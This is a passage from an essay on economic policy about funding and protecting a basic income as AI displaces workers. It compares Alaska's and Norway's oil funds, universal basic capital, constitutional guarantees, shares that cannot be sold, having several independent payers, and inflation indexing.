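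By 2025 Alaska's Permanent Fund held more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. A 5% payout would have been $6,000 each, but most of that money went to the state government. The dividend has never fallen to zero, which suggests that a popular payment is hard to abolish. But in 2016 the governor alone cut it in half, which would have halved the income of anyone living on it.

### Norway pays for services instead

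Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, put Norway's fund at $1.8 trillion. Per person, that is about what a $12,000 annual basic income would need at a 4% payout. Norway reached this level after about 30 years of saving oil money for a population smaller than that of many American states, and the fund still pays no personal dividend. Norwegian governments aim to spend an average of about 3% of the fund each year through the ordinary budget. That is around $9,600 per person, and it helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions.

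The Norwegian approach gives more to people with greater needs, because a cancer patient can use far more than $9,600 of care. Hospital care doesn't cover a laid-off worker's rent, but Norway also has generous unemployment and disability benefits. Its spending rule is a political commitment with less legal force than Alaska's constitutional protection of the principal, yet successive governments have mostly kept to it. This suggests that agreement between parties can matter as much as the legal design, although Norway has also benefited from large revenues from other taxes.

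### Universal basic capital

A government could give people investments of their own instead of running one public fund. Supporters call this *universal basic capital*. Berggruen and Gardels argue that a UBI is a "redistributive handout" that leaves ownership as concentrated as before, whereas people who own shares benefit directly as companies grow. They are right about ownership, but they also expect shares to avoid resentment between givers and takers. It isn't clear why a dividend on shares someone got for free would seem more earned than a cheque.

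People could also use a UBI to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho give several reasons for a government to provide shares anyway: many people would save too little, large funds can invest more cheaply, and concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous political power.

The United States has made a small start by giving every citizen born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in a "Trump Account" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, and a 4% payout would then be $96 a year. To pay $12,000 a year from age 18, the government would have to put in about $125,000 at birth. With 3.6 million births a year, that would cost $450 billion a year, less than a seventh of the gross cost of paying every adult now. But the payments wouldn't start for 18 years, so an accountant who loses a job to AI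 in 2027 would get nothing.

Anthropic proposes capital accounts that workers exposed to AI could draw on during a career change, according to the Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. These accounts would help sooner, but they are a form of savings, and an account that someone empties while looking for work can't permanently replace a wage.

### Writing the payment into a constitution

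A constitutional right to the dividend would have prevented Walker's veto. Removing it would take two thirds of each chamber of Alaska's legislature and a majority of voters. How well it protected people would depend on its wording and on the government obeying the courts. A right to "a basic income" with no stated amount would let legislators pay almost nothing, while a fixed amount would lose value through inflation. A guaranteed $12,000 that rose with inflation would be much stronger, but in a financial crisis it could force a government to close hospitals while still paying everyone the full amount, including billionaires.

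### Shares that nobody can sell

Shares in people's own names have better legal protection than a benefit. The US Supreme Court ruled in Flemming v. Nestor (1960) that Congress can change Social Security pensions, but the constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property.

People also need protection from having to sell their shares cheaply. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many were desperate for cash and sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova blames these sales for helping to create the oligarchs.

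In 1971 Congress also used shares that couldn't be sold, as part of a settlement of Native land claims in Alaska. It created companies owned by Alaska Natives, most of whom got 100 voting shares. The ban on selling has kept ownership in Native hands for more than 50 years, but it hasn't guaranteed a reliable income. Some companies have paid dividends of thousands of dollars a year and others very little, and one regional company went bankrupt in 1986. People born after the law passed got no shares automatically, although some companies have since voted to include them.

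Governments can also change the rules. In 2008, Argentina took over private pension accounts worth nearly $30 billion. Sometimes the owners want the rules relaxed. During the pandemic, Chile three times let people withdraw up to 10% of their pension savings. They took out about $50 billion, which left many with empty accounts.

Trammell and Ho describe an extreme form of protection in which each citizen owns some equipment and can switch it off remotely. This would restore something like the power to strike in an economy that no longer needs people's work. But it would also let hackers or angry minorities shut down power stations, and owners would lose income while their machines were off. Trammell and Ho present the scheme mainly to show how far the idea of control could be taken.

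### More than one payer

Suppose three independent payers each provide $4,000 a year, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year. The chance of losing everything in one year falls from 1 in 20 with a single payer to 1 in 8,000. The chance of losing at least some of the money rises to about 14%, but usually only one payer would fail, leaving $8,000. Having several payers would also make it harder for any one of them to punish someone by withholding money.

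Having several payers works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A federal UBI funded by taxes on AI, a public fund of AI shares and a grant of computing power would all shrink if AI profits collapsed. A fund that owns land, bonds and foreign companies would spread the risk better. Even then, one government could usually pass laws that affect every payer in the country.

### Automatic increases

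Linking the payment to prices protects people from the slow loss of buying power that Iranians suffered when their government left its payment unchanged. The United States has adjusted Social Security pensions for inflation automatically since 1975, without needing a new law each year. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that dividends could also rise in response to job displacement or a fall in labour's share of income, when people would need them more. The fund would still need enough money to pay the increase.

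An automatic formula also protects payments only if the law makes the state follow it. Alaska has had a formula linked to the fund's earnings since the 1980s, and it would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025. The formula is still in state law, but the state has paid less than it requires every year since Walker's veto.
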